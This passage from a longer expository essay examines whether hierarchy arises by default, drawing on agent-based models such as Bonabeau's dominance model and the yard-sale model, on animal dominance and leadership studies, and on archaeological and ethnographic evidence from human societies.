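The model became known through a version in *Phase diagram of a model of self-organizing hierarchies* (Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg, 1995), which puts the agents on a square grid and varies how densely they are packed. The agents wander at random, and when one tries to enter an occupied square, the two fight over it. Crowding therefore has the same role as λ. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007), a review of such models, reports the main result: society is egalitarian below a critical density and hierarchical above it.

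Under the original rule for fading, small strengths fade in proportion to their size, as in the calculation above, but large ones lose at most μ a day. For two agents the threshold is still λη = μ. But an agent who wins nearly every fight gains almost λ a day and loses no more than μ, so if λ exceeds μ, its strength can increase forever. With the numbers in the table, equality resists small disturbances up to one fight a day, but from 0.1 fights a day upwards a large enough gap would keep growing. Lacasa and Luque found that strengths under this rule grew too large for the computer to handle.

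In *Phase transition in hierarchy model of Bonabeau et al*, Stauffer reports that he and Sousa had found the sharp transition to be an artefact of strengths that never settle down. When they made all strengths fade by 10 per cent at each step, inequality rose smoothly with density. Stauffer then replaced the fixed steepness η with the group's current inequality, so that winning matters more in an unequal society. Inequality now jumped from zero to about a quarter on his scale when agents filled about 32 per cent of the squares.

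Lacasa and Luque showed that this jump depends on inequality at the start. When everyone is equal in Stauffer's version, the steepness is zero and a win has no effect on later odds, so the group stays equal at any density. Above the critical density, a hierarchy is also stable, but a group reaches it only if it starts out unequal enough. Stauffer's simulations reached it because he left out the new rule for the first ten steps, which let inequalities build up.

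They also reexamined the version with proportional fading and found that the averaged equations have a true threshold, which seems to contradict the smooth rise that Sousa and Stauffer saw. The likely reason is that the equations leave out chance. In Lacasa and Luque's main example η is 1, and after one fight between equals the winner has an 88 per cent chance of winning a rematch. With odds that sensitive, a few recent results can make a group look unequal even if the differences soon fade. The threshold therefore reliably shows whether small gaps tend to grow or shrink, but it is less reliable as a prediction that a real group will change suddenly.

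Later studies tested how much the result depends on the model's details. Malarz, Stauffer and Kułakowski, in *Bonabeau model on a fully connected graph*, still found a transition after removing the grid so that anyone could fight anyone. Schulze and Stauffer, in *Phase diagram in Bonabeau social hierarchy model with individually different abilities*, found that unequal abilities barely changed where the transition occurs. The relative weight of defeats had a much larger effect. According to *Asymmetry in hierarchy model of Bonabeau et al*, the critical density in Stauffer's version falls from 0.32 to 0.134 if a defeat counts twice as much as a victory, and to 0.006 if it counts four times as much. The range of densities that preserves equality can therefore be very small, ending in this last case with less than one square in a hundred occupied.

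Above the threshold, agents can also form classes instead of each holding a separate rank. Miyaguchi and colleagues simulated 32 agents and found stable societies with two classes and others with three. Members of the same class were equal in rank. At the same parameter values, the upper class could have eight members or twelve, depending only on how the group started, so the parameters can be enough to predict that equality will fail but not which hierarchy will replace it.

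### Links and money

The same kind of feedback can concentrate links in a network as well as strength in fights. In preferential attachment, a model that the physicists Barabási and Albert popularised in 1999, newcomers join one at a time and each links to one existing member. A member with twice as many links is twice as likely to get the new one.

When the network has t members, the s-th member to join has about √(t/s) links on average. With 10,000 members, the first therefore has about 100 links, the hundredth has ten, and the five-thousandth has between one and two. If newcomers chose at random whom to link to, the first member would have about ten links and the hundredth between five and six. Early members would still have more links because they have had more time to collect them, but preferential attachment makes the inequality much larger. The members differ only in when they arrived.

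Even so, the first member has only about half of one per cent of all link ends, and this share shrinks as the network grows. When a member's chance of getting a new link is proportional to the number it already has, the network forms many small hubs and no single centre. If a member with twice as many links were four times as likely to get a new one, one member would end up with nearly all the links. Concentration therefore depends here too on how steeply advantage builds on itself. Having more links does not give a member command over the others.

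The yard-sale model produces a similar result with money. Agents meet in pairs and bet a fixed share of the poorer one's wealth on a fair coin toss. No bet favours either agent on average, yet after enough bets one agent ends up with almost everything.

Two agents start with $100 each and repeatedly bet 20 per cent of the poorer one's wealth on a fair coin. After the first bet, one has $120 and the other $80. The next stake is $16, so the poorer agent will have $96 if he wins, which still leaves him behind, and $64 if he loses. A win and a loss, in either order, multiply a poor agent's wealth by 1.2 and 0.8, which leaves him with 96 per cent of what he had. A rich agent stakes a much smaller share of her wealth, so the same bets change it proportionally much less. The coin stays fair, so there is no winner effect in the odds, but the poor fall behind because every loss also reduces the amount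 they can win back.

Redistribution limits inequality, much as forgetting does in the Bonabeau model. Suppose that after each round every agent pays 1 per cent of their wealth into a pot, which is then divided equally. If one of 100 agents owned everything, that agent would pay in 1 per cent of it and each of the 100 would receive a hundredth of that payment, so nobody could stay at zero. With fair bets, even a small levy prevents one agent from keeping all the wealth, though a very small one still leaves large inequalities.

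The levy has to be larger if wealth also improves the odds, for instance because a rich trader can pay for better information. In the two-agent example, the richer agent's chance of winning might rise linearly from 50 per cent when the two are equal to 75 per cent when she owns everything. If we ignore luck, a levy above about 9 per cent after each bet then eliminates the average gap. With a levy of 5 per cent, the gap grows until she has roughly three-quarters of the money. In both the wealth model and the fighting model, equality holds when the levelling force removes a small gap faster than the feedback widens it.

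### Cooperation and one-way influence

The agents in Mao and Tino's simulation forage together, so the inequality there arises from cooperation, though they also compete for food and offspring. Its source also differs from that in the Bonabeau model, where experience makes identical agents unequal. Mao and Tino's agents keep the ability they were born with, and during their lives a record accumulates of which agents the others have accepted as speaker.

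Agents start with an ability of around 100. When three agents forage, the chance that one of them becomes the speaker grows exponentially with its ability, and abler agents also get a larger share of the food. When two agents breed, the child's ability is weighted nine-tenths to the better parent's ability and one-tenth to the parents' average, so parents with 102 and 100 would have a child with 101.9. Random mutation maintains differences between agents. Without it, children would stay close to their better parent and abilities would tend to become alike, so possible speakers would soon differ little.

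Mao and Tino ran each combination of settings 20 times for 30,000 steps and measured trophic incoherence, where lower values mean more hierarchy. When the typical mutation size was 0.1 or less, incoherence stayed above 0.9 whatever the initial spread of ability. At 0.5, only some runs became ordered. At 1, incoherence fell early and consistently. In the example they plot for that size, it eventually met their criterion for a stable hierarchy, which is a median below 0.45 with little variation between runs. They place the transition between 0.5 and 1 and call it "phase-like".

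Every foraging group had a speaker, even in the runs that stayed disordered. A leading role in each group was therefore not enough to produce a lasting hierarchy, because the same agents also had to keep getting that role.

Mutations of 0.5 or 1 are small compared with an ability of 100, and they matter only because of how the groups choose speakers. Suppose an agent with ability 101 forages with two others at 100. If its chance of speaking were proportional to ability, it would be 33.6 per cent, barely more than the one-third it would have if all three were equal. With an exponential rule that multiplies the odds by e (about 2.7) for each extra point, it is 57.6 per cent. Mao and Tino chose an exponential rule because they thought the proportional one gave too little weight to small gaps. Their rule makes very small differences in ability decisive, a condition Landau considered unreasonable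 for hens. A steeper or flatter rule would probably move the transition, so we can infer little about other systems from the value of 0.5 to 1.

The proportional rule comes from earlier work by Cédric Perret, Simon Powers and Emma Hart. Mao and Tino credit them with showing that individual differences and group size together affect whether hierarchy emerges. In a 2020 paper, *From disorganized equality to efficient hierarchy*, Perret and colleagues argue that group size drives the change to hierarchy because groups without leaders take longer to agree as they get larger. Agreement slows less in groups with a few influential members and many easily persuaded ones, so selection can favour both kinds of individual. This connects the two families of models, because the benefit of coordination helps produce leaders. It also gives group size a role that it doesn't have in the Bonabeau model, but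 only where members need to agree.

### Leaders who come and go

None of this explains why some groups keep one leader for decades and others replace theirs every year. In *Modelling transitions between egalitarian, dynamic leader and absolutist power structures*, Bryden, Silverman and Powers produce both patterns with a single model by varying how unequal relationships are.

The agents are identical and cannot force anyone into a relationship. In the main runs, 50 agents each maintain three relationships of their own choosing, and any number of agents may choose the same partner. Status stands for anything that gives influence, such as food, money or titles. At every step, each agent divides a fifth of its status equally among all its relationships. The two partners in a relationship pool their contributions, and the chosen partner takes a share q of the pool while the chooser takes the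 rest. Half the time, each agent then swaps the least valuable relationship it chose for one with a random partner.

Relationships with high-status partners tend to be more valuable, so agents keep them. The high-status partner receives slightly more from each relationship than it gives, and this feedback adds to its advantage. But a popular agent also has to divide its contribution among more relationships, which makes each one less attractive and gives others a chance to catch up.

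When q is close to one half, each pot is split almost evenly and no agent leads for long. As q rises, one agent at a time gains very high status but soon loses it to another. At higher values of q, one agent keeps the lead permanently. As q rises further, a second leader joins the first, temporarily at first, then permanently as q increases more.

These changes happen within a very narrow range of q. At q = 0.532, where the chosen partner gets 53 per cent of the pot and the other 47, there was exactly one leader for 98 per cent of the run. Yet the average leader lasted only about 7,000 of the two million steps, or 0.35 per cent. When one fell, another took over almost at once, so the hierarchy outlasted any individual's rank. A second leader appeared between q = 0.54 and 0.55. When each agent had more relationships, the transitions happened at even lower values of q.

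Bryden and colleagues describe their model as a form of preferential attachment. In the usual version links are permanent, so early leads last. In theirs, agents can drop relationships, and the model has one range in which no agent dominates and another in which leaders fall. They suggest that stored food and weapons made human relationships more unequal in the Neolithic and so moved societies from one phase to the next. But they chose the model's time scale to fit the archaeology and didn't test it against data, so the model only illustrates how such a change could have happened. The word "absolutist" in the title also suggests much more power than the model's "leader" has, since the leader is only the agent with the highest status and gives no orders.

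### Is equality the exception?

These models are a convincing argument that hierarchy can arise without serving a purpose. Identical agents can become sharply unequal through luck and feedback alone, and the inequality can last even if everyone would be better off without it. The models are much less convincing as an argument that hierarchy is inevitable. In the Bonabeau model, equality is as stable below the threshold as hierarchy is above it. Levies can also keep one member from dominating a group, as can the freedom to drop relationships.

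Whether hierarchy is the default therefore depends on where real groups fall relative to the threshold, which can't be determined from the models alone. Researchers would have to measure how often members compete, how much each result changes the next, and how quickly that effect wears off. A group of animals with short memories and plenty of space might stay equal indefinitely. A group in which defeats affect later contests far more than victories do could become ranked after very few fights.

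The feedback is hard to measure because an animal that has won its last three fights will probably win the next one whether winning changed it or it was stronger all along. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg (1999), in *Dominance Orders in Animal Societies*, warned that winner and loser effects in the data are as consistent with existing differences between individuals as with self-organization. One way to separate the two explanations is to let a group form its ranking, keep the members apart until they have forgotten it, and put them together again. The same order should return if ability determines rank, but often won't if luck and feedback do.

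## Animal groups: experiments and field studies

The study of animal rank began with Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, a Norwegian who learned to tell the hens on a farm apart and, from the age of ten, recorded which of them pecked which. According to Holme's *Universality out of order* (2022), Schjelderup-Ebbe noticed that if hen A pecked hen B, B did not peck A, and that A wasn't necessarily stronger, bigger or older. Two hens seemed to settle which would peck the other when they first met, and this changed only after some rare incident. In 1922 he published an account of this ranking, which he called a *Hackliste*, or pecking order.

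Schjelderup-Ebbe also drew a much larger conclusion from his birds, that "Despotism is the basic idea of the world" (quoted in Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022, *The centennial of the pecking order*). Later research supports his description of the hens far better than it supports this conclusion.

### How common rank is

Researchers now treat dominance as a relationship between two animals in which one consistently wins their repeated contests, and an animal's rank as a summary of its relationships with the rest of the group. In the mid-twentieth century, many researchers measured dominance by access to food or mates. This became a problem when they found that the animals that ate first, mated most and attacked most were often different.

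In their centenary review, Strauss and colleagues conclude that nearly all animal societies have some type of dominance hierarchy, by the modern definition, and that these hierarchies are more orderly than chance would make them. Researchers can check this by looking at three animals at a time. If coin flips decided the three contests between them, two of the eight equally likely results would be cycles, in which each animal wins once, and the other six would be orderly. Real groups have fewer cycles than chance would produce. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln (2015) reports that the biologist Daizaburo Shizuka and a colleague examined 172 groups from 113 studies, including primates, birds, fish and insects. In the vast majority, some three-animal patterns were far more common or far rarer than chance would predict.

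This is good evidence for the weak claim but less useful for the strong one, because this kind of rank mostly lets an animal control access to resources. For example, a dominant hen can drive another hen away from grain but can't make her fetch it.

### The same fish, twice

In *Individual differences versus social dynamics in the formation of animal dominance hierarchies*, Chase, Tovey and colleagues (2002) tested the obvious explanation for a pecking order, which is that abler animals win. They separated and reunited groups of cichlids, freshwater fish that establish dominance by nipping and chasing.

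Some of the fish met only in pairs. The researchers noted which fish dominated in each pair. They then kept the two apart for two weeks, long enough for them to forget each other, and reunited them. Other fish went through the same procedure in groups of four. Some of the results below come from a later account, Chase and Lindquist (2016), *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies*. The last column shows the results expected if the second ranking were unrelated to the first.

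| Second meeting | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated pairs: same fish dominates | 94% | 50% |
| Pairs within groups of four: same fish dominates | 75% | 50% |
| Groups of four: exactly the same order | 27% | 4% |
| Groups of four: all four fish change rank | 18% | 37.5% |

As a control, the isolated pairs show that the differences between fish that decide a contest hardly changed in two weeks, so growth or illness can't explain why the groups formed different orders the second time. If each of the six relationships in a group had been as repeatable as an isolated pair's, and independent of the others, about 69 per cent of the groups (0.94⁶) would have formed the same order again, but only 27 per cent did.

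Ability still matters in groups. A group was over six times as likely to repeat its order as it would have been by chance, and pairs within groups repeated theirs 75 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Chase and colleagues concluded that differences between the fish play a significant part, but that high proportions of linear hierarchies also require social interaction. An observer who knew every fish could be fairly confident that a group would form a ranking, but much less confident about each fish's place in it.

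Winner and loser effects explain hierarchies less well than the models might suggest. In another cichlid species, which shows a loser effect but no winner effect, fish that had just lost a fight lost 87 per cent of their next contests in isolated pairs. In groups of four, they lost only 59 per cent, which was not significantly different from half. A model fitted to pairs could therefore badly overstate how much one defeat raises the chance of another in a group.

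According to *Integrating behaviour, physiology, and immune response to social stress in fish* (2026), fish can infer rank by watching others interact. A fish that sees fish B beat fish C, and C beat D, may give way to B without ever challenging it. The centenary review also concludes that groups form more linear hierarchies when their members can respond to each other's contests.

### Orders that keep breaking and mending

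A pecking order is also less stable than the usual diagrams suggest. Chase and Lindquist describe 14 groups of four hens that researchers watched for 12 hours over two days. The hierarchy changes repeatedly if one updates it after every attack instead of adding up the attacks over a quiet period. One group switched between a strict order and an order with a cycle five times on the first day and four times on the second. About half the groups had a cycle at least once.

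Chase and Lindquist think two rules are enough to explain this. Every pair in the group interacts, and cycles turn into orderly trios much faster than the reverse. Suppose A has pecked B and C, and B has pecked C. If C then pecks A, the three form a cycle, which by the second rule will probably not last long. It might end when A pecks C again, or when C pecks B, which would leave C on top. A simulation with these two rules fitted the hens' behaviour well.

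The rules describe what hens do more than they explain why, since the tendency to repair cycles is itself one of the rules. Chase and Lindquist took the rules from studies of hens. They suggest that many other species follow them too, but this remains a hypothesis, and they exclude elephants, hyenas and dolphins, whose alliances make the hierarchy more complex.

In some species, ability or birth explains much more. *Behavioural and neural correlates of social hierarchy formation in a sex-changing fish* (2025) reports that hierarchies formed rapidly and followed body size. Young spotted hyenas inherit their mothers' rank by convention. *Self-organizing dominance hierarchies in a wild primate population* (Franz, McLean and colleagues, 2015) reports that male baboons' attributes strongly influenced their contests, but that past wins and losses also had an effect. The cichlid result therefore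 shows that rank does not always reflect ability, but not that ability is unimportant in every species.

### Choosing whom to attack

If animals know something about the ranking, it should affect whom they attack. Hobson, Mønster and DeDeo (2018), in *Aggression heuristics underlie animal dominance hierarchies*, looked for this effect in records of aggression from 172 groups of 85 species. They measured how strongly each group's attacks concentrated on particular differences in rank, and how far below the attacker the usual target ranked. They then compared these values with simulations in which animals were equally likely to attack any lower-ranked member, apart from a varying share of random attacks.

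This simple rule was enough to account for the observations in 133 groups (77 per cent). In 13 per cent, animals preferred to attack those just below them, which Hobson and colleagues call the close competitors pattern. In 9 per cent, they preferred to attack those far below them, which the researchers call bullying. One group fitted none of the three patterns. Neither group size nor captivity consistently explained the differences, and groups of the same species sometimes followed different patterns.

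Hobson and colleagues also simulated groups of ten animals that knew only their own record of wins and losses and couldn't recognise one another. Most groups still appeared to follow the simple downward rule. When the effects of winning and losing were set to realistic strengths, fewer than 2 per cent of groups showed the close competitors pattern and at most 2.3 per cent showed bullying. A basic hierarchy can therefore arise among animals that know very little, while the more selective patterns probably need further information about rank. Hobson and colleagues caution that this information could come from a visible signal, such as a marking, instead of from memory.

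The data for most groups don't show how long this information takes to acquire, because observations began after the groups had formed. *Social Feedback and the Emergence of Rank in Animal Society* (Hobson and DeDeo, 2015) followed two newly formed groups of captive monk parakeets. Large-scale order in their aggression appeared after one week, and from then on the birds mainly attacked others close to their own rank.

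*Risk-taking incentives predict aggression heuristics in female gorillas* (2025) found that the gorillas' preferred targets also changed with their social setting and needs. The researchers suggest that conditions that encourage attacks on higher-ranked animals could flatten a hierarchy, while conditions that encourage attacks on lower-ranked ones could reinforce it.

### Who leads when the group moves

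A high-ranking animal might still control the group, for instance by deciding where it goes. Researchers can now test this because GPS devices have become small enough for animals to carry. In 2010 Máté Nagy and colleagues fitted the devices to ten homing pigeons and measured, for each pair of birds, which one turned first and how long the other took to follow. According to Zafeiris and Vicsek, the flock had a clear order of leadership, though it changed over time. This leadership order was nothing like the birds' ranking at the food.

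Watts, Pettit and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of experience-based stratification in homing pigeon leadership hierarchies*, built flocks in which half the birds had flown from the release site before and half had not. The birds did not divide into leaders and followers by experience. Freeman, Mann and colleagues (2010) studied pairs in *Group decisions and individual differences* and found that the bird that kept more closely to its own route when flying alone was more likely to lead.

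Benjamin Pettit and colleagues tracked flocks of up to 40 pigeons and found that faster birds tended to become leaders. The fast birds were no better than the others at finding their way home before the group flights, but they were better afterwards, apparently because leading had taught them more about the route. Researchers who tested the birds only at the end might have concluded that the flock had chosen its best navigators as leaders.

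Even a bird that consistently leads its flock has little power over the others, because they follow unprompted and it cannot punish those that don't. Xie and Zhang (2024) report in *Dynamic Leadership Mechanism in Homing Pigeon Flocks* that flocks tend to have fixed leaders in steady flight but that leadership changes during turns.

Baboons have pronounced dominance hierarchies, which makes them a harder test of whether rank brings control. In 2015 Ariana Strandburg-Peshkin and colleagues published a study of a wild troop whose members wore GPS devices, looking at moments when some baboons set off and others had to decide whether to follow. The baboons did not simply follow dominant animals. If two factions headed less than about 90 degrees apart, the rest tended to go between them. If the angle was larger, they chose one direction, usually the larger faction's. When the factions were similar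 in size, the choice looked random.

One troop is a small sample, but *Compromise or choose* (2024) found the same pattern in two groups of vulturine guineafowl, a ground-dwelling African bird. Any member could start a movement, but the others were more likely to follow males, so animals can share decisions without having equal influence. In the baboon troop, *Both Nearest Neighbours and Long-term Affiliates Predict Individual Locations During Collective Movement* (2016) found that a baboon's movements depended mostly on four to six neighbours. Over periods longer than ten minutes, they depended mostly on its preferred companions. Personal ties therefore still matter when the majority sets the direction.

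Leadership of group movement differs in other species, including other baboons. In Guinea baboons, all adults can start a departure with a high degree of success, according to *Coordination during group departures and progressions in the tolerant multi-level society* (2021), whereas researchers describe males as dominating travel decisions in hamadryas baboons. Zafeiris and Vicsek also cite a herd of 15 cows in which higher-ranked animals had more influence on movement, and a household of six dogs in which leading on walks correlated with dominance.

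Dominance can make an animal a worse leader. Inverse, a news site, describes an experiment in which researchers taught male cichlids that a coloured light meant food was coming, then put each into a group that didn't know this. Groups with a trained subordinate male quickly agreed which light to follow, while those with a trained dominant male took far longer, if they agreed at all. We therefore can't work out how many animal groups have leaders, let alone commanders, by counting dominance hierarchies.

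### Colonies without a commander

Social insects are the hardest case for the strong claim, because their colonies are large, long-lived and well coordinated. A honeybee colony has a queen, but she doesn't give orders. This is clearest when a colony splits and thousands of bees leave with the old queen to find a new home. *Honeybee Democracy* (2010), by the biologist Thomas Seeley, describes how they choose one.

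A honeybee swarm hangs from a branch while a few hundred scouts inspect hollow trees and other cavities as possible nest sites. A scout that finds a good site returns and dances to indicate its direction and distance. The better the site, the more times the scout repeats the dance. Other scouts follow these directions, inspect the site, and dance for it if they find it good. Each scout dances less after each return trip and eventually stops, so a site loses support unless it keeps attracting new scouts.

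Suppose a scout bee repeats her dance 90 times after her first visit to an excellent site, another repeats hers 30 times for a mediocre one, and each cuts the number by 15 after every further visit. The first scout will perform 315 dances (90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15) and the second only 45. The first scout starts with three times as many dances as the second but ends up with seven times as many, and recruits widen the gap further. Scouts also butt their heads against bees that dance for rival sites, which makes those bees more likely to stop. Once roughly 20 to 30 scouts gather at one site, they return and signal the swarm to prepare for flight.

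The process involves the same kind of feedback as the models of rank, since early support attracts more support. But the support builds for a site, and the scouts that found it gain no lasting influence over the others. Feedback can therefore lead a group to favor one option without giving any member a higher rank.

Ant colonies divide their work in a similarly decentralised way. In a common model, each ant has a threshold for each task and becomes more likely to start as the need grows. If s is the strength of the stimulus, such as the amount of waste in the nest, and θ is the ant's threshold, the chance that she responds is

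s² / (s² + θ²)

When the stimulus is 10, an ant with a threshold of 5 responds 80 per cent of the time, while an ant with a threshold of 20 responds only 20 per cent of the time. If the ants that usually clear the waste die, waste accumulates and the stimulus rises. When it reaches 20, the second ant responds 50 per cent of the time, so she takes over much of the work without anyone reassigning her. Deborah Gordon's studies of harvester ants found another mechanism, in which foragers are more likely to leave the nest when they frequently meet others returning with seeds.

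These colonies are durable exceptions to the claim that every complex system of agents needs or develops a commander. Laying nearly all the eggs doesn't let the queen decide where the swarm lives or which ants collect food, though a defender of the claim could point to it as an extreme form of inequality.

Rank also reappears among insects when they compete to reproduce. In some ants without a separate queen caste, such as *Dinoponera quadriceps* of Brazil, every worker can mate and lay eggs, but normally only the top-ranked one does. The workers just below her fight over their places, because one of them may succeed her. Thibaud Monnin and colleagues reported in 2002 that the top ant may smear a high-ranking challenger with a chemical from her own sting. Low-ranking workers then hold the challenger down, sometimes for days, and she typically loses her rank.

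This comes much closer to social power than anything in a pigeon flock, since one ant keeps her position partly because others use force on her behalf. But her power is over who may breed, and the foragers still find food without her instructions. The low-ranking workers also have their own reason to help her, since they are usually her daughters and so are more closely related to her offspring than to those of one of their own sisters who might replace her.

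### The animals that researchers choose

The finding that nearly all animal societies have rank comes from a very uneven sample. *DomArchive* (Strauss, DeCasien and colleagues, 2022) collects a century of published contest data, with over 243,000 interactions in 436 datasets, but it covers only 135 species. There are around 11,000 species of birds alone. Hobson and colleagues warn that birds and primates are overrepresented in the data they used.

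The archive's compilers looked for papers that cited measures of hierarchy, used software for ranking animals, or contained phrases such as "linear dominance". That is a sensible way to find data on contests, but someone who studies a species that rarely fights is unlikely to write such a paper. The archive can therefore show what hierarchies look like where researchers have found contests, but not what proportion of animal societies have a hierarchy, however many species it includes.

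Selective publication can also make hierarchies look less orderly than they are. In a study of 31 flocks of willow tits, over 90 per cent had linear hierarchies, but the published examples were the exceptions, which were the study's subject. The groups in the archive average about 14 members, so they provide little evidence about herds or shoals of thousands. Many comparisons also reuse the same records. For example, Hobson and colleagues used the data that Shizuka had analysed, so their study does not independently confirm that rank is widespread.

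### Where rank recurs

Animals that form clear rankings usually have something to fight over. *Dominance in a socially dynamic setting* (2022), a study of ravens that forage in groups, describes dominance as a way of regulating access to resources. The resource must be one that an animal can keep from others, such as a small heap of grain, a mate or the chance to lay eggs. Grass spread over a hillside gives animals less reason to fight. Honeybee scouts have little to gain from defeating one another because they will all live in whichever site the swarm chooses.

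The same animals also have to keep meeting. A loser that never meets the winner again cannot yield to it, and an animal that can easily leave is harder to dominate. The centenary review lists subordinates' ability to leave among the factors that affect the value of high rank.

Recognition makes a ranking more stable, because two animals that remember their last fight needn't repeat it. But simple hierarchies can form without it, as they did among the simulated animals of Hobson and colleagues, and paper wasps can judge status from facial markings. Insects also include the bumblebees that Zafeiris and Vicsek describe as despotic, which contradicts their claim that the first dominance hierarchies appeared with fish. They chose that date because they consider recognition so important. Where animals can't tell one another apart and have no status signals, as in many large shoals, leadership tends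 to pass to whichever members are hungriest or best informed at the time.

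## The archaeological and historical record of human societies

Human societies range from foraging bands of a few dozen people to states of more than a billion, and they provide the longest record for testing whether scale leads to hierarchy. Over the past 10,000 years, larger societies acquired more officials, more tiers of government and, usually, greater differences in wealth. The evidence that growth also concentrates power is much weaker.

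### Why larger groups might need leaders

Johnson (1982), in *Organizational Structure and Scalar Stress*, gave the best-known reason why group size should matter. In a group that decides by consensus, everyone may have to talk to everyone else, which means 15 pairs in a group of six and 66 in a group of twelve. Johnson, an archaeologist, called the resulting strain scalar stress. In experiments with small groups, leaders emerged most often in groups of about six. Larger groups without leaders agreed less, and their members were less satisfied with the group's performance. Groups of fewer than six sometimes did better without a leader.

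Many foragers decide by consensus in camps much larger than six people. Johnson thought they managed this by dealing with one another as families. In his main example, the !Kung of southern Africa, rainy-season camps had about 15 people in three nuclear families, while the two dry-season camps he had data for averaged 40 people in three or four extended families. He called this arrangement a sequential hierarchy. It is nested but has no command, since each family can settle its own view first and nobody needs lasting authority over the camp.

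Johnson also had figures on serious disputes, which were mostly about sharing meat, gifts, laziness or stinginess. Camps of 40 to 60 people had three or four a year. A camp of 100 to 150 had one about every two weeks, or roughly 26 a year, 6.5 to 8.7 times as many. The larger camp had 2.5 times as many people, 6.3 times as many pairs of people and, by Johnson's estimates, about 7.5 times as many pairs of extended families. The rise in disputes best fits the rise in pairs of extended families, as his theory predicts, but the dispute counts are too rough to rule out pairs of people. If any two people were about equally likely to quarrel, disputes would rise almost as steeply, however the camp made its decisions.

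Johnson was cautious about using population to explain political complexity. In a sample of 24 societies, the number of types of political official correlated at 0.905 with the size of the largest political unit, with both on a logarithmic scale. Among the ten societies with 50 to 500 people, the correlation was −0.02. The correlation exceeded 0.9 only when the sample included Thailand, which had 20 million people.

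He also quotes the anthropologist Robert Carneiro, who wrote that if a society grows and remains united, "it must elaborate its organization". Remaining united is an important condition, because a growing group can also split. A village that divides when it gets too quarrelsome enters such a sample as two small societies, not as a large one without officials. Part of the correlation may therefore arise because groups without officials rarely stay together long enough to become large.

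### Seshat's measure of complexity

The Seshat databank makes it possible to test the relationship between size and organisation on many more cases. *Rise of the war machines*, a study that uses the databank, describes its basic unit as the polity, meaning any independent political unit from a self-governing village to an empire, however centralised. Seshat's researchers chose areas of roughly 100 by 100 kilometres around the world and recorded the polities that occupied each one over time.

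Peter Turchin and colleagues published the main result in 2018, using data on 414 polities from 30 areas. They combined 51 variables into nine scores. Three measured size: population, territory and the population of the capital. The hierarchy score averaged the number of administrative, military, religious and settlement levels. The government score counted features such as judges, professional soldiers and full-time bureaucrats. The other four covered infrastructure, writing, kinds of texts and money.

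Turchin and colleagues then looked for the weighted sum of the nine scores that captured the most variation between polities. If the scores were unrelated, the best sum would capture little more than a ninth of it. The one they found captured about three-quarters, so someone who knows a polity's population can make a good guess at its number of levels and the range of its officials. The pattern held across regions that had little contact with one another, so the spread of one local tradition is unlikely to explain it.

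Some of this correlation follows from arithmetic. If each official supervises ten others, an administration needs another level whenever it grows tenfold, but this doesn't explain why the offices form a tree. The scores also don't measure who controls the offices. A society ruled by an elected council and one ruled by a hereditary king could get the same score if each had six levels of officials below the ruler.

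This correlation also can't establish what caused what. In a later study, Turchin and colleagues (2022) used conditions in one century to predict complexity in later ones. The best predictors were agriculture and advances in warfare, such as iron weapons and cavalry. That suggests large states formed at least partly because organised groups conquered or outcompeted their neighbours, not only because large populations were difficult to manage.

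### Fix's chain from energy to hierarchy

The political economist Blair Fix argues that hierarchy grows with energy use. In his account, societies that use more energy per person have larger machines and projects, which require more people to work together. Because people can keep track of only a limited number of others, large institutions organize their members into chains of command. In a 2017 paper, Fix compared modern countries and found that those with higher energy use per person tended to have larger firms and governments. In later work, he measured hierarchy by the share of workers who are managers and found that it also rose with energy use.

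A self-employed potter has no manager. If every manager supervises ten people, a firm of 11 has one manager (9 per cent of the total) and a firm of 1,111 has 111 (10 per cent). The share of managers should therefore rise as people leave self-employment for firms, then level off as firms grow, even though the chain of command keeps getting longer.

Managers give orders, so Fix's measure reflects command more directly than Seshat's does. But countries that use a lot of energy also tend to have more schooling, larger markets and more reliable courts, any of which could help firms grow. Large institutions also build power stations, so the causation may run both ways. In 2019 Fix applied a model based on modern institutions to past societies. It predicted that inequality rose steeply as societies moved from foraging to farming, then increased little afterwards. The prediction is worth testing,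 but a model built from modern firms cannot show that having managers made ancient farmers unequal.

### Foragers who hold leaders down

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that even small bands have to work to stay equal. If he is right, scale is not the only obstacle to equality. In a 1993 survey of 48 small societies, from foraging bands to simple chiefdoms, he collected reports of people joining forces against anyone who tried to dominate them. They criticised him, mocked him, ignored his orders or moved away, and in extreme cases they killed him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the many dominate the few who would otherwise rule them.

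The ethnographer Richard Lee described a mild way the !Kung discouraged hierarchy. When a hunter killed a large animal, the others complained about how thin it was, and good manners required him to agree. One man told Lee that this stopped successful young hunters from thinking of themselves as chiefs. Lee also learned of a community that eventually joined together to kill a man who had killed several people.

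Boehm's account supports part of the case that hierarchy arises by default. If people constantly have to restrain would-be rulers, the wish to rule must be common, and Boehm believed humans inherited it from their ape ancestors. But a group can keep up this restraint for generations. Like the fading of old victories in the Bonabeau model, it removes a lead before the lead can grow. Restraint may depend on scale, because neighbours in a camp of 40 can see what a bully is doing and agree on a response much more easily than strangers in a city can.

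Researchers disagree about how equal foragers are. Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes and Chris von Rueden argued in 2025 that anthropologists have often confused equality with personal independence. Members of a band may have very different reputations, and men may have more influence than women, even though everyone refuses to take orders. People also often share because others keep asking, so sharing doesn't prove that they value equality.

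Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued in 2022 that recent foragers may be poor models of earlier ones, because many recent foragers live in places that farmers did not want, while some earlier foragers lived on rich coasts and rivers. The peoples of North America's Northwest Coast lived mainly from fishing and did not farm, yet they had nobles and slaves, so hierarchy doesn't require agriculture. Forager societies also differ too much for anyone to assume that equality was the original human condition everywhere.

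### Seasonal chiefs and cities without palaces

In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow reject the idea that all societies develop in the same sequence, from equal bands to states with rulers. Some of their best examples are societies that changed their political arrangements every year. When groups such as the Cheyenne and Lakota gathered on the North American Plains for bison hunts and ceremonies, they appointed police who could whip offenders or destroy their property. The police lost these powers when the groups dispersed, and different people usually held the job the following year.

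The Plains case partly supports the argument from scale, since coercion appeared when many people came together. Claude Lévi-Strauss, who visited the Nambikwara of Brazil in 1938, described the opposite pattern. Their chiefs gave orders during the dry season, when people travelled in small bands, but had to rely on persuasion in the rainy season, when several hundred people lived together in villages. Later ethnographers questioned how regularly the Nambikwara moved between bands and villages, so the Plains case is more reliable evidence. It shows that people can create an authority with the power to coerce and dissolve it on schedule.

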